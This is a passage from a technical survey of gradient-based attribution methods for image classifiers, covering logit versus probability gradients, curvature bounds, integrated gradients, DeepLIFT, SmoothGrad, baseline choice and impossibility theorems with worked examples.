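If half the units are active and the data vary in half the directions, this is 0.35, however long training lasts. Starting with smaller weights or penalizing their size reduces it. Real images fit the assumption only approximately. In CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values each, 216 directions account for 95% of the variance.

These slopes measure real sensitivity. Melamed and colleagues also proved that, under stronger conditions, a small step in a direction without data is enough to flip the classification. The slopes are misleading only when used to judge what the model uses on realistic inputs.

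Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, measured how strongly image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 respond to small changes that keep an image realistic and to small changes that do not. They estimated which changes keep an image realistic with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. Classifiers with standard training responded more to random changes that made images unrealistic than to equally large changes that kept them realistic. Weak penalties on the gradient's length reduced the response to unrealistic changes and left the response to realistic ones roughly constant. Stronger penalties reduced both responses, and accuracy fell steeply.

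### Adding the same function to every logit

Logits raise a separate problem, which Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, set out in one line of algebra. Let g be any function of the input, and add it to every logit fᵢ. Then

exp(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ + g) = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ),

because exp(g) cancels. Every probability, and with it the training loss, stays the same at every input. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

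For example, suppose a classifier gives classes A and B the logits x₁ and 0. Adding 100·x₂ to both logits leaves the probability of A at 1/(1 + exp(−x₁)), so x₂ has no influence on the classification. But the gradient of A's logit with respect to (x₁, x₂) changes from (1, 0) to (1, 100).

The gradient is accurate here, since the logit does rise by 100 when x₂ rises by 1, and occlusion would show the same effect. The mistake is to treat one logit as the prediction. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend that pixel-deletion tests measure the change in probability or accuracy rather than in the logit.

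Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, point out that two training runs could produce networks with the same probabilities near an input but very different logit gradients. How likely this is depends on the training. The derivatives of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits are the entries of p − y, the predicted probabilities minus the target probabilities, which sum to zero over the classes. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the average of the final layer's weight vectors. With many classes, that average starts out small because random vectors tend to cancel. A large term shared by all the logits is unlikely to arise in the final layer by accident, but the loss does not penalize one that is already there.

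### Which output to differentiate

Differentiating the probability removes the shared term. For class t, the chain rule gives

∇pₜ = pₜ(1 − pₜ) · [∇fₜ − Σₛ αₛ·∇fₛ],  αₛ = pₛ / (1 − pₜ),

where the sum runs over all the other classes. The weights αₛ add up to 1, so anything common to all the logits cancels inside the bracket. What remains is a contrast between class t and its rivals, in which the likeliest rivals count most. If a photograph could show a husky or a wolf, fur that raises both logits equally largely drops out.

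*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) contains a similar formula for Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to combine a network's internal feature maps into a heatmap. According to the paper, subtracting the heatmaps of rival classes removes regions that belong to those classes.

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated an experiment that compares the gradients of the logit and the probability. On nine networks trained on ImageNet, they nudged the pixels in the direction each kind of gradient indicated, by at most 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Following the logit's gradient raised the logit, while following the probability's gradient, or the difference between the gradients of the target logit and its strongest rival, raised the probability and the accuracy.

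The drawback of using probabilities is that their gradient contains the factor pₜ(1 − pₜ), which is close to zero for confident predictions. Lerma and Lucas accept logits for methods that this affects, and suggest log pₜ as a third option, for which the factor is 1 − pₜ. The log-odds, log(pₜ/(1 − pₜ)), avoid both difficulties because their gradient is the bracketed term itself. At any one input, the gradients of the probability, its logarithm and the log-odds rank the features in the same order. The choice among them matters when someone averages gradients over many inputs or penalises them in training.

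Some evidence favours explaining logits instead of probabilities. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), gradient-based methods localised better when they explained logits. But a localisation score measures whether an attribution map marks the right region, and a region can raise the logits of several classes without determining which of them the model predicts.

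Ripples cause the same problem when the output is a probability. If the log-odds of a class are x₁ + 0.01·sin(1000·x₂), the slopes of its probability at the origin are 0.25 for x₁ and 2.5 for x₂, so x₂ again ranks first, with a slope ten times as large. Srinivas and Fleuret similarly argue that adding a wave of height ε and frequency m to the loss changes its value by at most ε but can change each slope by m·ε. They also say that the loss gradient is almost zero for confident predictions, so slight noise left over from training can dominate it.

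### How curvature limits the turning of the gradient

In the sine example, the inputs (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.00157) are about 0.01 apart, and both give an output of 0. The gradient is (1, 10) at the first and (1, 0) at the second, so x₂ drops from the top of the ranking to a score of zero. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) derives a limit on such changes.

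Consider all the inputs at which the output has the same value c. They form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Dividing the gradient by its length gives a unit vector n(x), which preserves the relative importance of the features. As x moves along the surface, n(x) turns, and the surface's principal curvatures measure how fast. For two nearby inputs p and q on the surface,

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, q) ≤ β·C·d(p, q).

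Here λ_max is the principal curvature with the largest absolute value in the neighbourhood, and d(p, q) is the length of the shortest path along the surface from p to q. That path can be much longer than the straight line between them, so inputs that look almost identical can have very different gradients. The second inequality holds for networks with softplus units, which compute ln(1 + exp(βz))/β, a smooth version of the ReLU, as long as the gradient doesn't shrink to zero nearby. The constant C depends on the weights.

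The bound is an upper limit, so a large change is possible when the curvature is high, but not guaranteed. In the sine example, |λ_max| is 10,000 and the bound is about 100, which is uninformative because two unit vectors can never differ by more than 2. The bound is informative when the curvature is low.

A lower β makes the kinks gentler and tightens the bound. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore proposed replacing the ReLUs with softplus units, with β around 1, when computing the explanation, while leaving the model that makes the predictions unchanged. In the zigzag above, this cuts the slope at x = 0.0005 from 10 to about 0.001. It can also raise a slope that is zero only because the input falls just short of a kink. For ReLU(x − 0.1) at x = 0, the slope rises from 0 to 0.48. For a network with a single unit, they proved that softening is equivalent to averaging the gradient over noisy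 copies of the input, which is the idea behind SmoothGrad. Both softening and averaging give the gradient of a different function from the original model. For instance, a softened unit with β = 1 outputs 0.69 when its input is 0, where the ReLU outputs 0.

The later paper by Dombrowski and colleagues removes the condition that the two outputs be equal. If the Hessian's size never exceeds H along a path between two inputs, the gradient changes by at most H times the path's length. The paper also describes how people can alter inputs or models to change explanations while keeping predictions the same.

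### Training networks with less curvature

Instead of softening only the explanation, developers can train a network to have less curvature in the first place. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, measure curvature relative to the gradient,

C(x) = ‖H(x)‖ / ‖∇f(x)‖,

with a tiny constant added to the denominator. Multiplying f by ten leaves C unchanged, so a model can't lower it merely by making its outputs smaller. If f is roughly quadratic near x, moving a distance r changes the gradient by at most a fraction r·C(x) of its length.

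Computing Hessians during training is slow, so the training method penalises a quantity that is easier to compute. Every unit is a softplus, shifted so that an input of 0 gives an output of 0. The network learns each unit's β under a penalty that favours low values. Other parts of the design limit how much each layer can stretch its input. The table gives averages over CIFAR-100 test images, using gradients of the loss.

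| Training | Gradient length | Normalised curvature | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% |
| Low curvature | 22.0 | 70 | 77.3% |
| Penalty on gradient length | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2% |
| Both | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3% |

Low-curvature training reduced curvature by three quarters without making the gradients any smaller, and it barely changed accuracy. Networks that combined it with a second method had gradients about ten times as stable under random noise as those of standard networks. The combination took 3.5 times as long to train, and the design doesn't cover the attention layers that language models use.

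Even so, the gradient is reliable only over short distances. By Taylor's theorem, the error of the linear estimate over a distance r is at most ½·C·r times the product of r and the gradient's length. The factor ½·C·r reaches one half at r = 0.04 when C = 25, and at about r = 0.004 when C = 271. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.04 spread evenly over a CIFAR image moves each value by 0.0007, which is less than one step on a 256-level brightness scale. These figures use average curvature, although a guaranteed bound requires the maximum, and the true error may be far below the bound. But they don't support using the gradient to predict what happens when an object disappears from the image.

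### Smooth maps and faithful maps

In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) studied how smoothing an explanation affects its faithfulness. They treated a saliency map as a sum of waves and computed its average frequency, which is high when the map is grainy. They measured how unfaithful a method is by its explanation gap, the difference between the average frequency of its map and that of the plain gradient.

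On a ReLU network trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the plain gradient had an average frequency of 0.390 in the paper's units. SmoothGrad lowered it to 0.286, a gap of 0.104 from the network's exact gradient. In a network trained with softplus units (β = 0.9), the plain gradient had a frequency of 0.202. Training a smoother network thus produced a smoother map than SmoothGrad did, with no gap, because the map was still the exact gradient of the model in use.

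The researchers stopped training both networks at a modest 60% validation accuracy to make them comparable. When they let training run for about 200 epochs, smoother networks reached lower accuracy, unlike the low-curvature networks on CIFAR-100. In vision transformers, which process images as sequences of patches, ReLU units gave slightly smoother gradients (0.239) than the smooth GELU units (0.248), the reverse of what the theory predicts. Mehrpanah and colleagues suggest that transformers violate one of the theory's assumptions.

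This work uses "faithful" in a narrow sense. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, so the gap can't show whether the gradient identifies the features that matter. The misleading gradient in the sine example would count as perfectly faithful. The practical measure is weaker still, because it compares only average frequencies. If a map is shifted sideways so that it highlights the wrong part of the image, its frequencies don't change and the gap stays at zero.

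### Whether a stable gradient is a truthful one

If the gradient stays stable over the whole of a change to the input, it accurately predicts the effect of that change, because the effect equals the average slope times the size of the change. This is why some training methods require small gradients on masked features throughout a neighbourhood. A gradient that is stable only over a shorter distance may not predict the effect, because a kink like the one in ReLU(x − 0.1) may lie just beyond that distance.

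A gradient can also be stable without showing whether the model depends on a feature. The term 100·x₂ in the logits of A and B has the same slope everywhere but no effect on any probability. A slope can also be constant in a direction in which real data never vary, and it then doesn't show how the model treats real data. Conversely, the slope of 10 in the sine example is unstable but accurate for changes of 0.0001.

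Training for stability changes the model, so the new gradient may describe the new model accurately, but it can't show whether the old model relied on a feature. Training that is too strong can suppress responses to real differences between images, as the falling accuracy in the 2023 experiments of Srinivas and colleagues suggests.

An experiment by Srinivas and Fleuret shows that a map can look good without describing the particular model it is meant to explain. They trained several versions of a network on CIFAR-100, including one with a penalty on gradient length. They used each version's gradients to choose the least important pixels, replaced those pixels with the image's average value, and fed all the results to the same standard network. The penalised version's gradients were better than the standard network's own at finding pixels that the standard network did not need. One likely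 reason is that smoother maps mark the object, which most classifiers use. If so, a map from another model could score well on such a test and still miss a shortcut feature that only the standard network had learned.

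## Methods that average or accumulate gradients

The gradient at a single input can miss a feature whose effect has saturated and exaggerate one that only causes small, rapid fluctuations in the model's output. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and SmoothGrad are widely used methods that try to reduce these errors by using more than that one gradient. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT compare the input with a baseline, while SmoothGrad averages gradients at points near the input.

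### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed accumulating slopes along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. The score of feature j is

IGⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂ⱼf(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα,

which is the feature's change from the baseline times its average slope along the line. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the scores of all the features add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. It holds for smooth functions, and for ReLU networks unless the line runs along a kink.

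For f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x) at x = 1, with baseline 0, the score is

∫₀¹ 5·exp(−5α) dα = 1 − exp(−5) = 0.993.

This is the full rise, whereas gradient times input gives 0.034. Integrated gradients also works when the function has small, rapid oscillations. For x₁ + 0.01·sin(1000·x₂) at (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0), the scores are 1 and about 0.008, which equal the effects of changing each feature from its baseline value. Integrated gradients always recovers these effects when the model is a sum of one-feature functions, because each score then equals fⱼ(xⱼ) − fⱼ(x′ⱼ).

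Software replaces the integral with an average over m points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum of the scores within 5% of f(x) − f(x′), though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. In the example above, taking the slope at the end of each step gives 0.874 with 20 steps and 0.944 with 50. Comparing the sum with f(x) − f(x′) reveals this numerical error, but not whether the scores measure what the user wants to know.

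When features interact, there may be several defensible ways to divide the output among them. Suppose f(x) = min(x₁, x₂), with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients follows the straight line from baseline to input, along which x₁ is always the smaller, so it gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. Yet setting x₂ to 0 reduces the output from 1 to 0. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over every order of switching the features from baseline to actual value, gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these results somewhat subjective. But anyone who reads the zero from integrated gradients as a sign that the output doesn't depend on x₂ will be wrong.

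### DeepLIFT

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes DeepLIFT, which avoids the integral. DeepLIFT runs the network once on the input and once on a reference input, which serves as the baseline, and records how much each unit's activation differs between the two. It then runs a backward pass as for the gradient, but replaces each slope with a multiplier, the ratio of a finite output change to a finite input change. The multiplier is the weight for a linear layer, and the Rescale rule sets it to Δy/Δx for a ReLU or another function of one input.

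The function y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) is 0 at the origin and rises to 1, where it stays once x₁ + x₂ reaches 1. At (1, 1) both slopes are zero, and setting either input alone to 0 leaves y unchanged, so the gradient and occlusion both give each feature a score of zero. With (0, 0) as the reference, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, and the ratio of these changes gives a multiplier of ½. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so each feature gets a score of ½.

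Multiplying finite ratios layer by layer has a drawback, because the chain rule holds for slopes but not in general for finite changes. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with two networks that compute the same function:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)),  g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

For the input (3, 1) and reference (0, 0), DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for network f but 2 and −1 for network g, although both networks compute the same function. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. So DeepLIFT scores depend on how a network is implemented as well as on the function it computes.

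The Rescale rule also gives the larger input of min(x₁, x₂) a score of zero. Shrikumar and colleagues offer a second rule, RevealCancel, for such cases. It handles positive and negative contributions separately and averages over the order in which they enter the unit, which gives each input a score of half the minimum.

Several other methods replace the gradient's backward pass with their own rules. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) tested eight such methods and found that only DeepLIFT's maps depended on the parameters of the later layers, which distinguish the classes. Some of the others repeatedly multiply by matrices without negative entries, and a long product of such matrices maps almost every vector to the same direction. DeepLIFT mixes positive and negative contributions at each linear layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, its maps also stopped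 depending on the later layers.

### SmoothGrad

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, addressed noise instead of saturation. They moved a photograph by an amount too small to see and found that the slopes for a single pixel changed sharply, although the classification stayed correct. They therefore averaged the gradient over n copies of the input with random noise added:

SG(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ), where each εₖ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

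SmoothGrad averages the gradients from many noisy copies of an image. Smilkov et al. (2017) recommended adding noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the pixel range, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They judged the resulting maps by eye because they had no correct maps to compare them with, and they left open the possibility that some of the "noise" in the original gradient maps reflects how the network works.

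In the sine example, averaging corrects the ranking if the noise is wider than the ripples and there are enough noisy copies. Gaussian noise multiplies the average slope in x₂ by exp(−(1000σ)²/2), which is 0.61 for σ = 0.001 and practically zero for σ = 0.01, while the slope in x₁ stays at 1. These values assume infinitely many copies. With 50 copies, the score of x₂ has a standard deviation of about 1, as large as the score of x₁. Reducing that standard deviation to 0.1 takes 5,000 copies.

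SmoothGrad does little against saturation. For 1 − exp(−5x) at x = 1, noise with σ = 0.1 raises the score only from 0.034 to 0.038. It can, however, detect a kink close enough for the noise to cross. For ReLU(x − 0.1) at x = 0, the same noise raises the score from 0 to 0.16.

The noise also produces inputs that can't occur. For a pure black or white pixel, half the noisy copies have a brightness outside the valid range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) treats the probability of such samples as a measure of the noise that SmoothGrad itself adds, and reports values as high as 12.6%.

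### How positive and negative slopes cancel

Let f(x) = 4x(1 − x), which is 0 at x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 0.5 and returns to 0 at x = 1. At x = 1, with baseline 0, integrated gradients gives

∫₀¹ (4 − 8α) dα = 0.

The slope at x = 1 is −4, and lowering x to 0.5 raises the output by 1, but the positive and negative slopes between 0 and 1 cancel, so x gets a score of zero. Every complete method gives this score, whatever path or propagation rule it uses, because completeness requires the scores to sum to f(1) − f(0) and x is the only feature.

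SmoothGrad fails in the same way on f(x) = x² at the origin. Adding noise ε to the input gives a slope of 2ε, and the noise has mean 0, so the average slope is 0 at every noise level.

Squaring the slopes before averaging them stops positive and negative slopes from canceling. The average squared slope is 4σ² for x² at the origin, and 16/3 for 4x(1 − x) along the line from 0 to 1. By the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, adding Gaussian noise of variance σ² to one feature gives the output a variance of at most σ² times the average squared slope. A small average therefore rules out large effects from typical changes of that size. A large average is much weaker evidence of a large effect, because squaring also prevents the cancellation that removed the ripples in the sine example, where the average squared slope is 50 for x₂ and 1 for x₁.

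The table applies these scores to four functions. The last two columns use σ = 0.1 and exact averages.

| Function, input and baseline | Gradient | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad | Average squared slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − exp(−5x) at 1, baseline 0 | 0.034 | 0.993 | 0.038 | 0.002 |
| 4x(1 − x) at 1, baseline 0 | −4 | 0 | −4 | 16.6 |
| x² at 0, baseline −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.01·sin(1000x) at 1, baseline 0 | 5.6 | 0.008 | 0 | 50 |

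Moving x by 1 or less can change the output by about 1 for the functions in the first three rows, but by no more than 0.02 for the function in the last. Yet each of the four scores is at least as large in magnitude for the last function as for at least one of the first three, and the gradient and the average squared slope are largest for the last.

### The choice of baseline

For the same model, 4x(1 − x), and the same input, x = 1, integrated gradients gives 0 with baseline 0, −1 with baseline 0.5, and 3 with baseline −0.5. As with gradient times input, a feature that equals its baseline value always gets a score of zero, so black pixels get zero when the baseline is black.

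Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no content, such as a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros. A score near zero isn't enough by itself, because a photograph of a microscope could be altered imperceptibly until its score for "elephant" is zero. If that photograph were the baseline, the microscope would influence the attributions. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline by asking what one wants to measure differences against. For DNA sequences, they used the typical frequencies of the four letters, or averaged the results over shuffled versions of the sequence.

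Expected Gradients draws many baselines from the data and averages the results, as *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) explains. The score no longer depends on one arbitrary baseline, but results from different baselines can now cancel. If the baselines are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average output of 4x(1 − x) is ⅔, so any input where the output is also ⅔ gets a score of zero. This happens at x = 0.79, even though the slope there is −2.3.

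### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that these failures affect a whole class of methods. They consider a user who sees only a feature's score and wants to know how the output responds when that feature changes by up to δ from its current value.

Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Completeness here means that the scores add up to f(x) minus the model's average output over a distribution of baselines, which can be a single baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

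Bilodeau and colleagues express the user's question as a hypothesis test. Under the null hypothesis, the output within distance δ follows some curve g₀, such as a constant. Under the alternative it follows another curve, g₁, such as a rising line. The user applies a rule that turns the score into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. The rule's specificity is its lowest probability of correctly keeping the null hypothesis, over all models that follow g₀. Its sensitivity is its lowest probability of correctly rejecting it, over all models that follow g₁. For every complete and linear method and every such rule,

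specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignores the model and rejects at random with probability τ already reaches this limit, with a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ, so by this standard the score is no better than guessing.

The theorem assumes that the feature has a continuous range of values extending beyond the neighbourhood, and that at least some of the baseline distribution lies in the outer part. It also assumes that the class of possible models contains functions that follow g₀ or g₁ inside the neighbourhood and continue as straight lines outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions when g₀ and g₁ are piecewise linear.

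The proof exploits the freedom to choose the model's behaviour between the neighbourhood and the baseline. Let x = 1, δ = 0.1 and the baseline be 0, and consider three models:

- Model A outputs 0 everywhere.
- Model B equals 10(x − 1) from 0.9 to 1.1. Below 0.9, where its output is −1, it follows a straight line back to 0 at x = 0.
- Model C outputs 0 from 0.9 to 1.1 and follows a straight line from there down to −5 at x = 0.

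Models A and B both have f(1) − f(0) = 0 and so get a score of 0, although A is flat near the input and B has a slope of 10. Model C is as flat as A near the input but gets a score of 5. Adjusting the outer line can pair any behaviour near x with any score. A rule that uses only the score must reject with the same probability r for A and B, so its specificity is at most 1 − r and its sensitivity at most r, which gives the theorem.

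Integrated gradients satisfies completeness and linearity, but Bilodeau and colleagues show that these properties don't help to answer the user's question. Sarpong and Commey summarise their theorem as a different claim, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

### How far the theorem reaches

Specificity and sensitivity are measured in the worst case over the whole class of models, so a single pair like A and B is enough to show that a rule fails. The gradient also fails by this standard when δ is fixed, because a kink within distance δ of x can change the output without affecting the slope at x.

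Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient gains an advantage as δ shrinks. If no second derivative exceeds L in absolute value and δ is at most ε/(2L), the slope perfectly separates models whose output changes by at most δε/2 from those whose output changes by more than δε. A smaller δ doesn't help complete and linear methods, because the baseline stays just as far away.

Restricting the model could weaken the theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that limiting its slopes isn't enough, because the construction also works with lines with small slopes. Limiting its curvature helps more. Suppose a model has one feature, whose value x is a distance d above its baseline, and the feature's score is φ. If the model's second derivative never exceeds L in absolute value, Taylor's theorem implies that φ/d differs from the slope at x by at most ½·L·d. With d = 1 and L = 2, a score above 1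 guarantees a positive slope. For 4x(1 − x), where L = 8, the score would have to exceed 4, so a score of 0 doesn't determine the sign of the slope.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* extends this idea to any number of features. It proves that every attribution that satisfies the paper's three axioms equals the gradient times the difference from the baseline, plus a remainder. If small changes to the model change the attribution only slightly, the bound on the remainder is proportional to the largest curvature. Complete methods and the gradient therefore agree for a nearly linear model. The bound is not useful for ordinary image classifiers over the distance from a photograph to a black image, because their curvature is far too large.

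Bilodeau and colleagues also looked for failures that do not depend on a worst case. They considered the models a·xⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and concluded that a complete method gives a score with the opposite sign to the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. But their proof assumes that the baseline distribution has mean zero, a condition missing from the statement of the result. Without that condition, the error rate can fall well below 25%. For n = 2, it is 31% with baselines of −0.8 and 0.8 in equal parts, but only 2% with a single baseline of 0.8.

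### Experiments on eight datasets

Training might tend to produce models for which the scores do work, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested networks trained on real data. They used five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in *E. coli* and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points. Average accuracy ranged from 80% for credit approval and CIFAR-10 to 100% for wine. The abalone networks, which predict a number, had a mean squared error of 4.5.

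For 20 test examples per network, they changed one feature at a time to 20 values within 10% of its range above or below its original value, and recorded the output. The recourse task was to tell from the score whether raising the feature increases the output more than lowering it. The shortcut task was to tell whether the output varies more than it does in 80% of comparable cases. They tried 40 thresholds for the score and plotted the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms.

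For SHAP and integrated gradients, almost all the curves lay close to the diagonal that represents guessing. On some of the tabular datasets, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a linear model around the input) did much better than guessing. On the images, every method performed close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on tabular data can be simple enough for local slopes to be informative.

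The recourse test may exaggerate the failure because it compares the raw score with a threshold. The score includes the factor xⱼ − x′ⱼ, which is negative whenever the feature lies below its baseline. Even for a linear model with a positive weight, an applicant with below-average income gets a negative score for income if the baseline is the average. A raise would then appear harmful, although dividing the score by xⱼ − x′ⱼ would give the correct weight. This problem affects SHAP and the version of integrated gradients that uses the mean as its baseline. It doesn't affect the version that uses each feature's minimum, which generally performed better. The shortcut test ignores signs, so its results are stronger evidence against the two methods. But even in that test, Bilodeau and colleagues approximated the integral with only 20 steps, which may have added some error.

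### Querying the model directly

As an alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues propose running the model on many changed inputs and looking at the outputs. Suppose that the output never changes by more than K per unit change in a feature, and that the user wants to detect any rise of at least ε within distance δ. If the output rises by ε somewhere, it must still be above its starting level within ε/K of that point. A random query lands in this interval with probability 2ε/(Kδ), so n queries detect the rise with probability

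1 − (1 − 2ε/(Kδ))ⁿ,

and they never raise a false alarm if the output is constant.

For ten pixels of a watermark that can change together, with K = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, they calculate that about 20,000 queries detect a dependence more than 90% of the time. The formula overestimates the chance of detection when the output peaks at the edge of the permitted range, because half of the interval then lies outside it. With ten pixels and a peak in a corner, the chance that a query succeeds is 1,024 times smaller, and 20,000 random queries would detect the dependence only 0.2% of the time. A regular grid with three evenly spaced values per pixel, or 59,049 combinations, avoids this problem and is certain to detect every such dependence.

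The guarantee depends on the value of K, which is rarely known for a deep network. If K were 10 instead of 1, the grid would need about 10¹⁴ combinations. But a grid over a single feature would still need fewer than 30 queries, so direct querying is practical for checking features one at a time.

### Recourse and robustness

Another impossibility result concerns people who want to change a model's decision. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, call an attribution recourse sensitive if it points towards a change the person can make that improves the result enough. They call it robust if it varies continuously with the input, so that nearly identical people get nearly identical advice. They prove that, for any way of measuring the benefit of a new output, there is a continuous model for which no attribution has both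 properties.

The function f(x) = x² shows why. Suppose a person needs an output of at least 1 and can change x by at most 1. Someone at x = 0.1 can succeed only by raising x, and someone at x = −0.1 only by lowering it. A continuous attribution that is positive for the first person and negative for the second must be zero in between, at x = 0. But a person at x = 0 can succeed by moving either way, which an attribution of zero fails to show.

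The gradient, 2x, is continuous and shows the correct direction in which to change x everywhere except at x = 0. Integrated gradients with baseline 0 gives x², which is positive on both sides of 0, so the direction is wrong for everyone between −1 and 0. Fokkema and colleagues give the practical example of an automated check that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. If the person is slightly lighter than the background, the advice should be to lighten the person further, and if slightly darker, to darken them.

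Fokkema and colleagues suggest returning a set of attributions, so that a person at x = 0 would see both options. Their result is narrower than the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues in that the conflict arises only near inputs where the right direction switches, but broader in that it covers every attribution method, including SmoothGrad and the gradient.

### New paths, weights and axioms

Much of the later work keeps completeness and changes the path. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) surveys several variants. Guided Integrated Gradients first changes the features with small gradients to avoid regions of high curvature. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a blurred image and gradually sharpens it. Other methods use generative models to keep the intermediate images realistic. These changes can reduce the noise accumulated along the path, but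 when a function has only one input feature, any complete method still gives that feature a score of f(x) − f(x′), so the feature in 4x(1 − x) still gets zero.

Implementations of a method can compute different quantities under the same name. The experiments in *FRInGe* (2026), for instance, use a version of Manifold Integrated Gradients that averages the gradients of a probability instead of integrating those of a logit, along a path between reconstructions of the images. Its scores need not add up to the difference in logit between the input and the baseline.

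*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) takes each change in output along the path and divides it among the features in proportion to exp(gᵢ²/τ), where gᵢ is the slope in feature i. Higher values of τ make the shares more equal. On eleven image classifiers, the attributions were on average about 47 times as stable under small changes to the input as those of the next-best method. The average lead was only 0.44% on tests that add or remove pixels in order of their scores to check how well the scores identify the pixels that affect the output.

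One possible reason is that the formula gives even a feature with zero slope a positive weight, because exp(0) = 1. Myana and colleagues found τ = 3 effective across several models. At that setting, if a model takes two inputs and returns x₁, going from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives x₁ a score of 0.58 and the unused x₂ a score of 0.42. The squared slopes also don't prevent cancellation, because they only determine how the change in output is divided among the features. A single feature receives the whole change, which for 4x(1 − x) is again zero.

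Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that satisfies their axioms, but later work found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four corrected sets of axioms, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a class of methods. Users who accept one of these sets are therefore committed to integrated gradients within that class. The proofs don't make a zero score evidence that the model doesn't depend on a feature, because the axioms include completeness, which forces the zero score for 4x(1 − x).

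*Feature Attribution from First Principles* proposes giving up completeness. It assigns scores to very simple functions, which equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside, and builds the scores for other models from these. With one natural choice of scores for the simple functions, and two features between 0 and 1, the score of x₁ is the model's output averaged over all values of x₂, and the score of x₂ is the output averaged over all values of x₁. If the model computes 4x₁(1 − x₁) and ignores x₂, then at x₁ = 1 this gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of ⅔. The framework allows other choices, but this one shows that giving up completeness does not by itself make scores reflect which features a model depends on.

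*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when several models fit the data equally well, no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. The Lean proof checker has verified the proof. If two features are strongly correlated, one trained network may rely mostly on the first and another mostly on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each network then changes between training runs, and a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about at least one of them. Averaging the attributions of many trained models restores stability by treating the correlated features as tied. The average describes what such models tend to use, so a developer who needs to know whether one particular network relies on a shortcut feature still has to test that network.

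## What tests on trained networks found

Researchers can check an attribution for a simple function such as x₁² + 0.1·x₂ by working out which features matter. They can't do this for a trained image classifier, so they have tested attributions indirectly, by randomizing the network's weights to see whether the attribution maps change, by removing highly ranked pixels to see whether the network's output falls, and by building datasets in which they know where the useful information is.

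### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, working down from the output layer and recomputing the saliency map after each step. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change substantially as the weights are replaced.

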